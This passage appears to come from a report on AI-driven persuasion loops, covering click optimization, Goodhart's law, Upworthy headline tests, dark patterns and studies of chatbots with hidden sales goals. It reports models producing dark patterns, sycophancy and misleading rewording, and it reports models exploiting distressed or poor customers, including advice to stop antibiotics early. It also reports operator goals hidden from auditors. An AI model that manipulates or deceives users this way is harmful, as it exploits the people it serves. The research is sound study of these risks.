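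*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. Making a text slightly more likely gains its reward r(y), but incurs a penalty of β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which grows as the text becomes more likely than it was at the start. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty must be the same for every text, because otherwise the model could do better by shifting some probability from one text to another. Setting r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) equal to a constant and rearranging gives the exponential. The result is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

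Suppose the starting model writes misleading text 2 percent of the time, and misleading texts all earn the same reward, which is higher than the reward for accurate ones. Training then multiplies the odds of misleading text by exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is the difference between the two rewards and β is the drift penalty. An advantage of 2β multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which makes 13 percent of the output misleading. An advantage of 4β multiplies them by about 55, which makes 53 percent misleading. A developer who halves β can therefore raise the misleading share from 13 to 53 percent even if the audience stays the same.

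The formula describes perfect training, which real training only approximates, and these advantages are hypothetical. Experiments are needed to measure how far actual models move.

An agent can get almost the same effect without changing the model's weights. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that write several texts and keep the one with the highest score. If the number of texts varies randomly in a particular way, and the scores are spread evenly, the output is nearly the same as the ideal trained model's. A company that promised never to train its model on clicks could therefore produce much the same ads as if it had, by generating enough drafts and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

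### Why a good measure goes bad

Clicks are often a reasonable measure, because people tend to click on things that interest them, and a headline nobody clicks on probably isn't serving its readers. But clicks become less reliable when an agent selects very hard for them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the gap between the goal and the measure. For the shop's ads, G might be how useful the page is to a reader, and ξ the extra appeal from exaggeration. Selecting for high M favors both high G and high ξ. The result depends largely on which of the two produces more extreme values.

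If both follow a normal distribution and G varies more than ξ, stricter selection keeps improving the goal. For example, if the variance of G is three times that of ξ and the two are unrelated, about three-quarters of any very high score reflects real value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. In another of their examples, extreme values of ξ are far more common than extreme values of G and occur mainly when G is low. A very high score then almost always comes from the gap, and the expected value of the goal falls toward zero as selection becomes stricter. Clickbait could plausibly work this way, since a page with little to offer leaves more room for exaggeration. But CTRs can't exceed 100 percent, so results about unlimited scores apply to them only loosely, and nobody can tell from the mathematics alone which case describes a particular audience.

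Khalaf and colleagues show that, for a broad class of selection methods, the true reward can follow only four patterns as selection gets stronger: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Rising and then falling seems the most likely pattern for a shop that starts with dull ads. The first few rounds replace vague headlines with clear ones, which benefits everyone. Once all the drafts are clear, exaggeration may be the main difference between the winning ads and the rest. An owner who saw better ads after a month and stopped checking would miss any later decline.

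The problem is also harder to see when the same content combines quality with tricks. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for engagement and can spend effort on quality or on tricks that raise engagement. Readers refuse content that isn't worth their time, so creators who use more tricks also tend to offer more quality. The researchers found the same correlation in Twitter data. Yet readers in the model can be worse off than if the platform had recommended content at random. The model also assumes that readers can judge content before they consume it, which a misleading headline prevents.

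*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs testing under the same selection pressure that it will face in use. A shop might find that clicks correlated strongly with customer satisfaction across last year's ads, all written by people. That would be a test under much weaker pressure than picking the top few of 5,000 machine-written drafts. The correlation might not hold among those few, which are the only drafts most customers would see.

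### When the argument fails

The argument depends on misleading drafts getting more clicks. If readers recognize them and scroll past, the same process makes them rarer. In the training formula, a disadvantage of 2β would cut the misleading share from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent. An audience that had already fallen for the "new rules" headline twice might well behave this way. Large archives of headline tests can help show whether misleading or sensational wording gets more clicks. Intuition can't settle the question, because when Ye and colleagues asked people to pick the catchier of two headlines whose CTRs differed significantly, the participants did no better than chance.

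Selection can also pick only from the drafts available. If every headline in a fixed set is accurate, the worst outcome is choosing the least helpful one. Similarly, a text with zero probability under π₀ keeps zero probability after ideal training. But language models give almost every sentence some small probability, so in practice excluding misleading drafts requires a filter, and filters miss some. If a filter reduced the misleading share from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one misleading draft in 100 would still be 18 percent. The click test would then favor the most clickable of the misleading drafts that the filter couldn't detect.

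Finally, the metric may already reflect enough of customers' regret. If a subscription business judges ads by how many customers are still paying after six months, ads that disappoint customers score worse, and the business may not need to count regretted clicks. This works only if customers find out that an ad misled them and can leave. The agent also learns much more slowly this way, so an owner who wants quick results will be tempted to go back to clicks.

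### A deceptive output without a deceptive aim

A system has a deceptive aim if it produces a text because it expects the text to cause a false belief. The output of the bandit in the example can deceive readers, but the bandit has no such aim. It stores views and clicks for each headline, and it would behave the same way if someone swapped the two texts while leaving their click-through rates unchanged.

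*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways a proxy can fail, three of which can happen without anyone manipulating it. The proxy may match the goal only imperfectly, the match may break down at extreme values, or the two may be correlated without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) defines the fourth, adversarial Goodhart, as a system actively manipulating the proxy, and notes that the models in its experiments weren't capable enough to do this. Models have improved a lot since then, so that finding is no longer very reassuring.

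When the agent prompts a language model to write its headlines, it is harder to tell whether misleading readers is an aim or a side effect. Suppose the agent asks the model why the "new rules" headline won. The model answers that readers feared a fine, and then writes "Cyclists face £50 penalty" with the product page in its prompt. It has used a theory about readers' beliefs to write something it had the information to know was false. That looks much more like an aim, even though the only instruction was to get more clicks.

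The right fix for the agent depends on whether the model aims to mislead readers. If the fault lies only in selecting headlines by clicks, deleting the headline and changing the metric should be enough. If the model is working out what readers will wrongly believe, it may do so again under the new metric, and perhaps in other tasks. Seeing the agent get around a filter doesn't show which is happening, because selection by clicks alone also finds whatever the filter misses. A better test would compare first drafts, before any selection, written with and without a click target in the instructions. If the model's weights are unchanged and it writes more false claims when given the target, selection can't explain the difference.

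## What do headline experiments show about what wins clicks?

Most of the public evidence about which headlines people click on comes from one American website, Upworthy, which launched in 2012 to find large audiences for "stuff that matters". Its founders learned early how much wording could matter, when a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" attracted 17 million views after they recaptioned it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The new caption contains nothing false, but it doesn't tell readers what the video shows.

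### How Upworthy tested headlines

In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of every headline and image test that Upworthy ran from January 2013 to April 2015. The archive holds 32,487 tests of 150,817 versions, with 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. For each article, Upworthy's staff wrote several headlines, sometimes with different images. The software showed each visitor one version at random, in a slot on the site's pages, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. It tested only one article at a time.

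Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped each test when they thought they had seen enough. The dashboard also showed a number labeled "significance", which compared each version with versions from earlier tests using a formula that the engineers kept changing. It wasn't statistical significance. The editors then picked a version for the whole site, sometimes one that hadn't won.

Upworthy was therefore running a persuasion loop with people involved at almost every step. The archive is good evidence of what Upworthy's readers clicked on, but humans wrote all the headlines in it.

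Individual tests were often too small to be reliable. Ye and colleagues calculate that the average version got 3,569 views, about half of what an A/B test needs to distinguish a click-through rate of 1.4 percent from one of 2.0 percent. Many of the results were probably due to chance, but researchers can overcome this problem by pooling thousands of tests.

### Negative words and group identity

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) tested whether negative wording attracts readers. They registered their predictions before receiving the main data, which covered about 105,000 headline variants and 5.7 million clicks. After they removed tests in which the headline didn't vary, 12,448 remained, with an average click-through rate (CTR) of 1.39 percent. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines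 for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the CTR by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

The 2.3 percent is a relative increase, from a CTR of 1.39 percent to about 1.42 percent, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 views. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, an A/B test would need about 2.1 million views of each headline to detect a difference that small. The bicycle shop's agent could never discover it from its own emails, but a system that learns from thousands of tests at once could, so small effects like this one are more relevant to a trained writer such as AdLlama.

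Counting words is a crude way to measure tone. The second most common "positive" word in the data was "pretty", which often means "fairly". Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original results and then had two language models score what the headlines meant. With those scores, negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer.

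The results for particular emotions are more mixed. Robertson and colleagues predicted that words expressing sadness, anger and fear would all attract clicks. Sadness words did slightly, anger words had no clear effect, and fear words reduced the odds of a click by 0.7 percent for each standard deviation increase in their share of the headline. These data don't support the idea that fear always attracts clicks, and they fit poorly with the bicycle shop story, in which the agent learned to frighten people. But a shop's mailing list isn't a news audience, and "Drivers can't see you" can alarm a cyclist without using any word that a dictionary lists under fear.

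Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, looked at words that bring group identities to mind. They analyzed 43,932 Upworthy headlines with 164 million views. Headlines with only negative language got 4.3 percent more clicks, those with only identity language got 5.9 percent more, and those with both got 9.9 percent more, which is close to the sum of the two separate effects. (The 4.3 percent is for a headline with any negative language, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.3 percent for each word.)

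The target of the negativity mattered more. Negative language about groups that readers didn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for their own groups. This is probably the Upworthy finding that would worry an operator most, because a publisher that asked an agent only for clicks could end up with headlines that disparage outsiders, even if every headline is accurate.

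### How much to leave out

Upworthy was best known for the curiosity gap, a style of headline that withholds enough to make people want the rest. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) tested the limits of this style. The researchers scored each headline by how concrete its words were, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. Names of people, places and organizations also got 5. They compared headlines within 8,977 tests that held the image constant.

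One analysis of headline tests found that a headline can be too vague or too informative. In the 8.7 percent of tests with the vaguest headlines, its model predicts that more concrete wording would get more clicks. In the 50.9 percent with the most concrete headlines, it predicts that more concrete wording would get fewer clicks, and in the rest it finds no significant effect. The differences are modest. At the most concrete end of the range, the model predicts a click-through rate of 1.17 percent for a relatively vague headline and 1.06 percent for a more specific one.

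An agent trained on these readers would therefore avoid headlines as vague as "You won't believe this". But it would include the amount of information that gets the most clicks, which needn't be the amount that helps readers decide whether to click. In about half the tests, Upworthy's own writers had been more specific than an agent maximizing clicks would be.

Upworthy's readers may also have had an unusual taste for vague headlines. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier results from laboratory and field experiments on curiosity headlines. Three were negative, two were positive, and four were indistinguishable from chance. *The curiosity effect* (Scacco and Muddiman, 2019) describes a field test that one of the teams behind these results also ran on nine local newspaper websites, where readers favored headlines that summarized the story.

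### A fault in the archive

In a December 2024 correction, Matias and colleagues reported that Upworthy probably hadn't assigned headlines to readers at random in 7,004 tests, or 22 percent of the archive. All of these tests ran between June 25, 2013, and January 10, 2014. The researchers began investigating after a scientist pointed out that some versions had received many more views than others in the same test.

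In a post about the episode, Matias says the likely cause was a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have stored a page with one headline, shown that page to everyone until the copy expired, and then done the same with the next headline. One headline might therefore have been shown to lunchtime readers and another to evening readers, so a difference in clicks could reflect who was online.

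The team asked seven groups that had published causal research on the archive to repeat their analyses without the suspect tests. None of the findings changed materially, and Robertson and colleagues' results were nearly identical. This is unsurprising, since the findings are averages over many thousands of tests, most of which were sound.

A business that acts on each test separately has less protection from faulty tests. For more than six months, Upworthy's editors chose headlines using tests that were probably faulty, and when Matias asked the site's former engineers years later, they couldn't recall what had gone wrong. An agent would also see the usual clicks and views for each version, and it would keep using the faulty tests unless someone had told it to check that the views were balanced.

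### Other audiences

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* presents the strongest challenge to the negativity finding and covers a much wider set of publishers, with more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world. On average, negative wording had no effect on engagement. The effect varied widely between platforms, and neither the content nor the structure of the sites explained the differences.

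The researchers then ran five experiments asking 8,369 people how likely they were to read articles with different headlines. People who wanted credible news tended to see negative headlines as attempts to manipulate them, and were less interested in reading the articles. The same wording could make articles more appealing to people who wanted entertainment. Stated interest is weaker evidence than clicks, but the explanation fits the Upworthy results, since most of the site's visitors had come for something enjoyable to share.

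Negative wording is still a concern even though its average effect across the 398 audiences was zero, because an agent only has to learn what works on its own audience. It would drop negative wording where readers distrust it and use more of it where readers respond. Two businesses could install the same agent with the same instructions and have very different newsletters a year later. Testing the agent on one audience would then be a poor guide to its behavior with another.

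### Letting an algorithm choose

At Upworthy, people decided when to end a test and which headline to use. Two research projects have studied what happens if a bandit algorithm makes these decisions.

Mao and colleagues used three days of data from Yahoo's front page, where editors wrote the headlines, to compare a bandit algorithm with Yahoo's usual one-hour A/B test. The bandit got 3.69 percent more clicks overall, mainly because it got 13.54 percent more in the first hour. Afterwards, its advantage was only 1 percent. For four out of five articles, the best headline consistently had the largest share of the traffic within 30 minutes, so an editor would have little time to catch a bad winner.

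The bandit also reduced views of inferior headlines by 71.53 percent, which Mao and colleagues describe as an improvement in user experience. However, "inferior" here means only that a headline had a lower click-through rate. In the bicycle-light ad example, the accurate headline had the lower rate.

LOLA, the system that Ye and colleagues built, gives the bandit a head start. They selected 17,681 Upworthy tests that compared headlines and used 70 percent of them to train a language model to predict a headline's CTR. On tests it hadn't seen, the model by itself picked the best headline 46.86 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. LOLA combines this model with the upper-confidence-bound rule. It treats each prediction as if it were the result of 1,000 earlier views:

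estimated CTR = (clicks + 1,000 × predicted CTR) / (views + 1,000)

If the model predicts a CTR of 2 percent for a headline that then gets 2 clicks from its first 200 views, the observed CTR is 1 percent, but LOLA's estimate is still 1.83 percent. To limit the damage from bad predictions, LOLA calculates an upper confidence bound both with and without the prediction and uses the lower one.

Ye and colleagues compared LOLA with an A/B test that spent a fifth of the traffic on testing, with a bandit that had no predictions, and with the language model alone. LOLA's advantage in clicks depended on how much traffic there was:

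| LOLA compared with | 50 views per headline | 1,000 views per headline |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | +8.69% | +5.08% |
| Bandit without predictions | +6.95% | +2.23% |
| Language model alone | +0.09% (not significant) | +5.02% |

With little traffic, nearly all of the benefit comes from the language model. An agent of this kind working for a small business would therefore choose headlines mostly by what had attracted other people's readers. The business's own customers would have little influence on the choice until the agent had shown them many headlines.

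Both projects simulated clicks using the click-through rates of real headlines, so no reader saw a headline because one of these algorithms had chosen it. The gains are plausible estimates of what the algorithms could do if readers' tastes stayed the same.

Neither team measured whether the headlines were accurate or whether readers regretted clicking, although both knew that counting clicks might promote clickbait. Mao and colleagues suggest giving less credit for a click if the reader leaves quickly. Ye and colleagues say that LOLA could optimize for time spent on the article instead. They also suggest having language models write the headlines for LOLA to test, which would remove the last human contribution to the content, since people now write all the headlines it tests.

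### From style to falsehood

A negative headline can be accurate, as "Flood kills twelve" is if twelve people died. These findings therefore don't directly show that optimizing for clicks produces deception.

Each Upworthy test compared headlines for the same article, and readers clicked slightly more often on the gloomier ones. This shows a preference for gloomier descriptions of the same facts, which is more specific than a taste for bad news. A writer can make a description gloomier by emphasizing the worst of the facts or by exaggerating. If both methods get the same number of clicks, an agent that counts clicks has no reason to prefer the honest one.

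One test that Ye and colleagues reproduce compared headlines about gas drilling in New York. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 views. A headline calling Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking" got 34 from 2,734, more than twice the rate. The claim about Ono is hard to believe if taken literally, but the result may not show that exaggeration gets more clicks. "Last chance" was quite possibly an exaggeration too, and a famous name may have attracted readers by itself.

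Settling this would require rating thousands of headlines against their articles and checking whether the less accurate ones won more often. That is difficult with the archive, which includes short excerpts and opening lines but not the full articles. Even those ratings would not measure deception, because an inaccurate headline deceives only the readers who believe it. Most people probably took the line about Ono as a joke or a figure of speech. A study of deception would need to ask readers what they believed after seeing the headline, including those who never clicked and so missed the correction in the article. None of the Upworthy studies did this, and Robertson and colleagues say they make no claims about readers' subjective experience.

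*Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a study of Spanish-language news, defines clickbait as deliberately omitting part of the information to arouse curiosity. This is narrower than the definition used here, which also covers exaggeration. Clickbait in the narrower sense needn't deceive anyone, because a reader who clicks to find out what "This" refers to in a headline knows that something is missing.

Such a headline could still be manipulative. The same study cites research suggesting that curiosity can create a strong, even involuntary, urge to act, which sounds like a way of bypassing judgment. But detective novels depend on the same urge, and few readers object. The difference may be whether the answer was worth the click, which a click count doesn't measure.

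### Does clickbait drive readers away?

Some evidence supports one premise in the case for the lowest risk tier, that content which misleads or annoys people loses its audience. *Clickbait Spoiling via Question Answering and Passage Retrieval*, a 2022 paper on filling in what clickbait leaves out, summarizes earlier research as finding that, overall, clickbait makes journalism seem less credible and lower in quality. It also cites a study that found clickbait had slowly declined over the previous decade. In the 398-platform study, people who wanted credible news were put off by headlines that seemed manipulative.

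Upworthy's own history supports this. By the end of 2013, journalists were calling it the fastest-growing media company in the world. But its later headlines had much lower click-through rates than its early ones. In Robertson and colleagues' model, each standard-deviation increase in the site's age goes with about 27 percent lower odds of a click, a far larger difference than any choice of words made. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new. In March 2015, co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year," and promised to change.

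It isn't clear how much of this readers caused. Facebook, which sent Upworthy much of its traffic, changed its ranking of posts in 2014 and again in 2016 to show people less clickbait. Upworthy's layout and mix of visitors also changed. CTRs could also have fallen because readers got bored, which would affect a widely copied honest style as much as a misleading one. If Facebook did have to step in, that is an argument for oversight, because no similar platform filters what an agent sends to a bicycle shop's mailing list.

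The most useful evidence would be whether individual readers came back after clicking on a disappointing headline. The Upworthy archive can't provide this because, to protect privacy, it contains no data on individuals, only daily figures for the whole site, such as the number of visitors and the average length of a visit. Surveys of credibility are a weak substitute, because people often return to sites they don't much respect.

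Even if readers do leave, an agent that measures only CTR may not detect the loss. Suppose each of the shop's emails gets 200 clicks from 4,000 subscribers, a CTR of 5 percent. If 1,000 people who never click get tired of the scares and unsubscribe, the same 200 clicks come from 3,000 people, and the CTR rises to 6.7 percent even though the shop has lost a quarter of its audience.

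## Do dark patterns pay, and do AI models produce them?

An agent that designs web pages would probably measure its conversion rate, the share of visitors who do what the business wants, such as signing up for the bicycle shop's maintenance plan. It could arrive at a dark pattern if the pattern converts more visitors than an honest page does and appears among the agent's drafts.

### What a dark pattern earns

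The best-known evidence on conversions comes from Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). The researchers asked a large sample of American adults about privacy, then told them they would be enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, free at first and then billed monthly, unless they declined. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers never charged them and explained the deception at the end.

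Each person saw a randomly assigned set of screens. The control group could accept or decline with one click. In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and anyone who picked the second had to confirm that they didn't want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added several pages about identity theft, and people trying to decline had to wait for a countdown on each page before moving on.

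Strahilevitz later presented the results to California's privacy regulator, and the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) published the slides:

| Version | Signed up | Signed up, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The difference between 42 and 37 percent implies that roughly one person in eight quit the aggressive version before the end. Luguri and Strahilevitz also asked participants about their mood and how free they had felt to refuse. Only the aggressive version caused a strong backlash. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated people. An agent that counted only sign-ups would not detect this difference.

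Their second experiment compared individual techniques. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to leave worked well, and loaded language worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act now did not raise sign-ups. The shop's agent is therefore more likely to arrive at the buried cancel link than at a false last-chance offer on bicycle lights.

A newer field experiment had similar results. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie-consent windows they saw on real websites. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern. Hiding the options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while purely visual changes had smaller effects. The draft is marked preliminary, and people care less about cookies than about a monthly bill. But participants were making ordinary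 browsing decisions, so it seems less likely that the earlier result occurs only in surveys.

Neither experiment shows that dark patterns are profitable in the long run. Some people who signed up for the protection plan would presumably have cancelled when the first bill arrived, and others disputed the charge. An agent that judged pages by same-day sign-ups would miss these cancellations and disputes.

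### Why an agent might settle on the mild version

These effects are much larger than those in the headline tests. By the same sample-size formula, an A/B test needs only about 100 people per version to tell a sign-up rate of 11 percent from one of 26 percent, while the headline comparisons needed thousands or even millions of views. A small shop with too little traffic to learn which adjectives its customers prefer could therefore still discover a dark pattern in an afternoon.

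If the agent counted only sign-ups, it would choose the aggressive version, which got the most sign-ups even when everyone who quit was counted as refusing. The shop's owner would then get angry emails, and a sensible owner might add a penalty for complaints, much like the penalty for regretted clicks. A large enough penalty would rule out the aggressive page. But the mild page gets more sign-ups than the honest one, so if it causes no more complaints, the agent will prefer it however large the penalty is. Penalizing complaints would therefore steer the agent toward dark patterns that customers don't notice.

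Anger is useful feedback, but the mild version got its extra sign-ups while provoking almost none. The owner would see more sign-ups and no extra complaints, and could reasonably conclude that the page had improved. This weakens the argument that misleading content loses its audience.

### Shop pages written by models

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models produce dark patterns. The researchers asked four models to design 15 common parts of a shopping site, such as a cart, a deal banner and a form for cancelling a membership, and to explain their choices. They repeated each request six times under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 1,080 designs. Four people with design training checked the results against a standard list of dark patterns, and the analysis kept only the patterns that at least two of them had marked.

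When the instructions gave no goal, 52.5 percent of the designs contained at least one dark pattern. The share was 46.7 percent when the instructions listed usability principles, a difference that could be due to chance. It rose to 68.3 percent when the instructions listed nine business goals, including maximizing sales, conversions and the click-through rate on ads.

The 52.5 percent figure should be discounted somewhat, for two reasons. The annotators counted a brightly colored button as a dark pattern if, according to the model's explanation, the color was meant to push people. Color accounts for 226 of the 1,061 instances they found, and many shoppers would not mind a red "Buy" button. The prompt also asked for designs that closely resembled a real shopping site, so a model that copied common industry practices was partly following instructions.

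Other designs are hard to excuse. Although nobody had asked for dark patterns, 82 percent of the membership cancellation forms contained one. Many stressed what the customer would lose by leaving, and the worst offered only a button to pause the membership. In 31 designs, mostly pop-up windows for creating an account or signing in, people could not close the window or undo what they had done.

The business goals specified quantities to maximize and left the methods to the model, so they didn't call for dark patterns either. The number of dark patterns rose from 294 to 504, and most of the additional ones were visual, such as prominent buttons and urgent colors. One model explained that its reds would "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". That sounds like a plan to influence the customer's emotions, but a model asked to justify a color may produce a marketing cliché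 regardless of why it chose the color.

Repeated requests for better results also seem to make dark patterns more likely. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues discuss, 20 people used ChatGPT to build a page for an imaginary shoe shop. They described what the shop wanted without suggesting a design. Only six of the first versions contained a dark pattern. After each person had asked twice for more sales or more newsletter sign-ups, all 20 pages did, with an average of five each. These patterns included invented customer reviews, made-up discounts and warnings of low stock. No visitors saw the pages, so the change came entirely from the repeated requests, and a persuasion loop includes a similar request in every round.

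Chen and colleagues compared the dark patterns their models produced with those in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites. Social pressure, such as messages about low stock or other people's purchases, made up 91 percent of the dark patterns on the human-made sites but 14 percent of those from the models. Steering users through the look of the page made up 6 percent on the human-made sites and 63 percent from the models. Chen and colleagues infer that models rely more on visual tricks than human designers do. However, the survey found its examples mainly by using software to search page text, so it would have missed most steering done through color or button size.

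The overall rates aren't comparable either, because the survey, which found dark patterns on 11 percent of sites, used a much narrower method. It also found plenty of deliberate deception by people. One company sold a tool for displaying fake orders under the heading "Fake it till you make it". Comparing agents with an honest human designer therefore makes human designers look better than they are, and nobody knows yet whether an agent would do worse than real designers do.

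Chen and colleagues also tested whether prompting could reduce dark patterns, using six of the components and two of the models. Telling the models to avoid deceptive design lowered the share of affected designs from 54 to 49 percent. Giving them a list of human values, including informed consent and autonomy, lowered it to 39 percent. With so few designs, even these differences could be due to chance.

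### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot can steer people without any buttons. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, put 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of the same models judge all the replies. They looked for six kinds of behavior, which occurred at these average rates:

| Category | What the chatbot does | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarizing it | 79% |
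| User retention | Cultivates a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presents itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favors its developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Shades the truth to agree with the user | 13% |

The overall average was 48 percent, and individual models ranged from 30 to 61 percent. These figures are weak evidence of how often the behavior occurs in normal use, because Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke it. The judges may also have favored models from their own families, since the Gemini judge rated Gemini models more leniently on brand bias than the other two judges did. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations have since replaced them.

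Sneaking, in which a model changes the meaning of a text while rewording it, is the category most relevant to marketing. The shop's agent spends much of its time rewording product descriptions, and a model that does this will supply misleading drafts even when it isn't optimizing for clicks. The lowest rate of sneaking in any model tested was 52 percent. The other categories mostly reflect the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions. Kran and colleagues expect the patterns to differ by product. For example, a model built to sell subscriptions might make customers feel ashamed to decline.

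Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 situations. Participants readily spotted commercial agendas, intrusions on privacy and claims of false authority, but often missed flattery and excessive politeness, which seemed like normal chatbot behavior. Most resisted the manipulation they recognized, though a few preferred it because they found it comforting or convenient. The sample is too small to establish how common each reaction is. The results do suggest that customer ratings would be a poor way to detect manipulation, since a flattering reply could earn a better rating than an honest one.

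### A goal the customer never sees

The closest look at commercial chatbots is *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), by a different team from AdLlama's. It covers assistants whose operator, the business that runs them, has put a sales target in the system prompt, the standing instructions that customers can't read. In the opening example, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a target, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

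To show that the target caused such advice, Jiang and colleagues first asked each model to choose between two options 20 times with no target. They kept the scenario only if the model clearly favored one option, then made the other option the target. Any rise in recommendations for the target must therefore come from the operator's instruction.

Each customer message also disclosed something personal: distress, money trouble, ignorance of the subject or having nobody to ask. A matched message said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. The comparison is necessary because a salesperson can use almost anything a customer says. Someone with plenty of money can be told to treat themselves. For each disclosure, the study calculated

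targeting = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

V is the share of replies that use the disclosure as a reason or as pressure to take the target option, decide at once or stop asking others. C is the same share for the matched message. Subscript 1 means the replies were written with the sales target, and 0 means without it. Suppose the target raises the share from 2 to 20 percent for customers who are short of money, and from 1 to 9 percent for those who aren't. Targeting is then 18 − 8, or 10 percentage points.

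The team collected 619,600 replies from 15 models, covering 540 everyday decisions. Two other models labeled the replies, and in a checked sample, the labels they agreed on matched human annotators' labels 96 percent of the time. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's option. In the nine open-source models, the share of replies that did so rose from 14 percent with no target to 54 percent with one. Three Gemini models pushed it in 86 to 91 percent of replies.

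Twelve models also targeted customers who disclosed distress or money trouble. Across the open-source models, targeting was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to know it, and having nobody to ask made no difference. In one example, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite urged a waiter who was short of money to save some by stopping a course of antibiotics early.

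How responsibility divides between the operator and the model depends on the instructions. In the basic version, the operator adds one sentence naming the option the customer should end up with. That sentence doesn't mention distress or poverty, so the model supplied the exploitative argument itself. Another version offers the assistant 100 points for each success and tells it to consider what the customer "believes, wants and fears". With that prompt, targeting in the open-source models rose to 11.6 points for distress and 15.8 for money trouble. The operator is more to blame here, because a prompt that asks about fears invites the model to use them. This version is also the most like a persuasion loop, although no real customers responded and the model learned nothing between conversations.

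Not all models behave this way. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in about 2 percent of replies or fewer, whatever the instruction. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31 percent of replies when given a plain target, but did so less often with customers who had money trouble than with those who didn't. In one case it told a customer short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. The newest Gemini model did target vulnerable customers, by about 20 points for both distress and money trouble. A business that changed its model could therefore change how it treated vulnerable customers without editing its instructions.

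Jiang and colleagues measured what assistants wrote, not whether customers followed it. They cite an experiment in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. This resembles the result for the mild sign-up page, which had a large effect and caused little anger.

### Catching it from the transcript

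An outside auditor usually can't read the system prompt, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether exploitation can be detected from the conversation alone. They trained small language models to distinguish sales pushes that exploit a disclosure from those that rely on the merits. On test sets split evenly between the two, the best detector was right 79 percent of the time from the reply alone and 83 percent when it could also read the customer's message. General-purpose models without special training reached at most 62 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

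Real conversations are less evenly split. In a more realistic mix, where 9.1 percent of replies were exploitative pushes, one of the better detectors caught 67 percent of them, and 65 percent of the replies it flagged were exploitative. For every 10,000 replies, it would catch about 610 of the 910 exploitative ones, miss 300 and wrongly flag about 320 others. That is accurate enough to choose transcripts for a person to read, but not to punish anyone automatically.

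The detector also works less well for the customers who most need protection. Among the open-source models, it missed 15 to 29 percent of exploitative pushes aimed at customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, compared with 8 to 16 percent for matched customers who had not. Sympathetic and exploitative messages use much the same words, since both mention the customer's trouble. Detection was even worse for kinds of vulnerability missing from the training data.

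Showing that the operator was behind a sales push is even harder. When the instructions told the assistant to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, detectors trained on open sales pushes did little better than chance at identifying whether a goal existed. Two human annotators scored 56 and 66 percent. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data helped a great deal, but an auditor would need to guess roughly how operators hide them. The exploitation itself remained about as detectable when the goal was hidden. An auditor could therefore show that a customer had received manipulative advice, but not whether the business had asked for it.

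### The missing experiment

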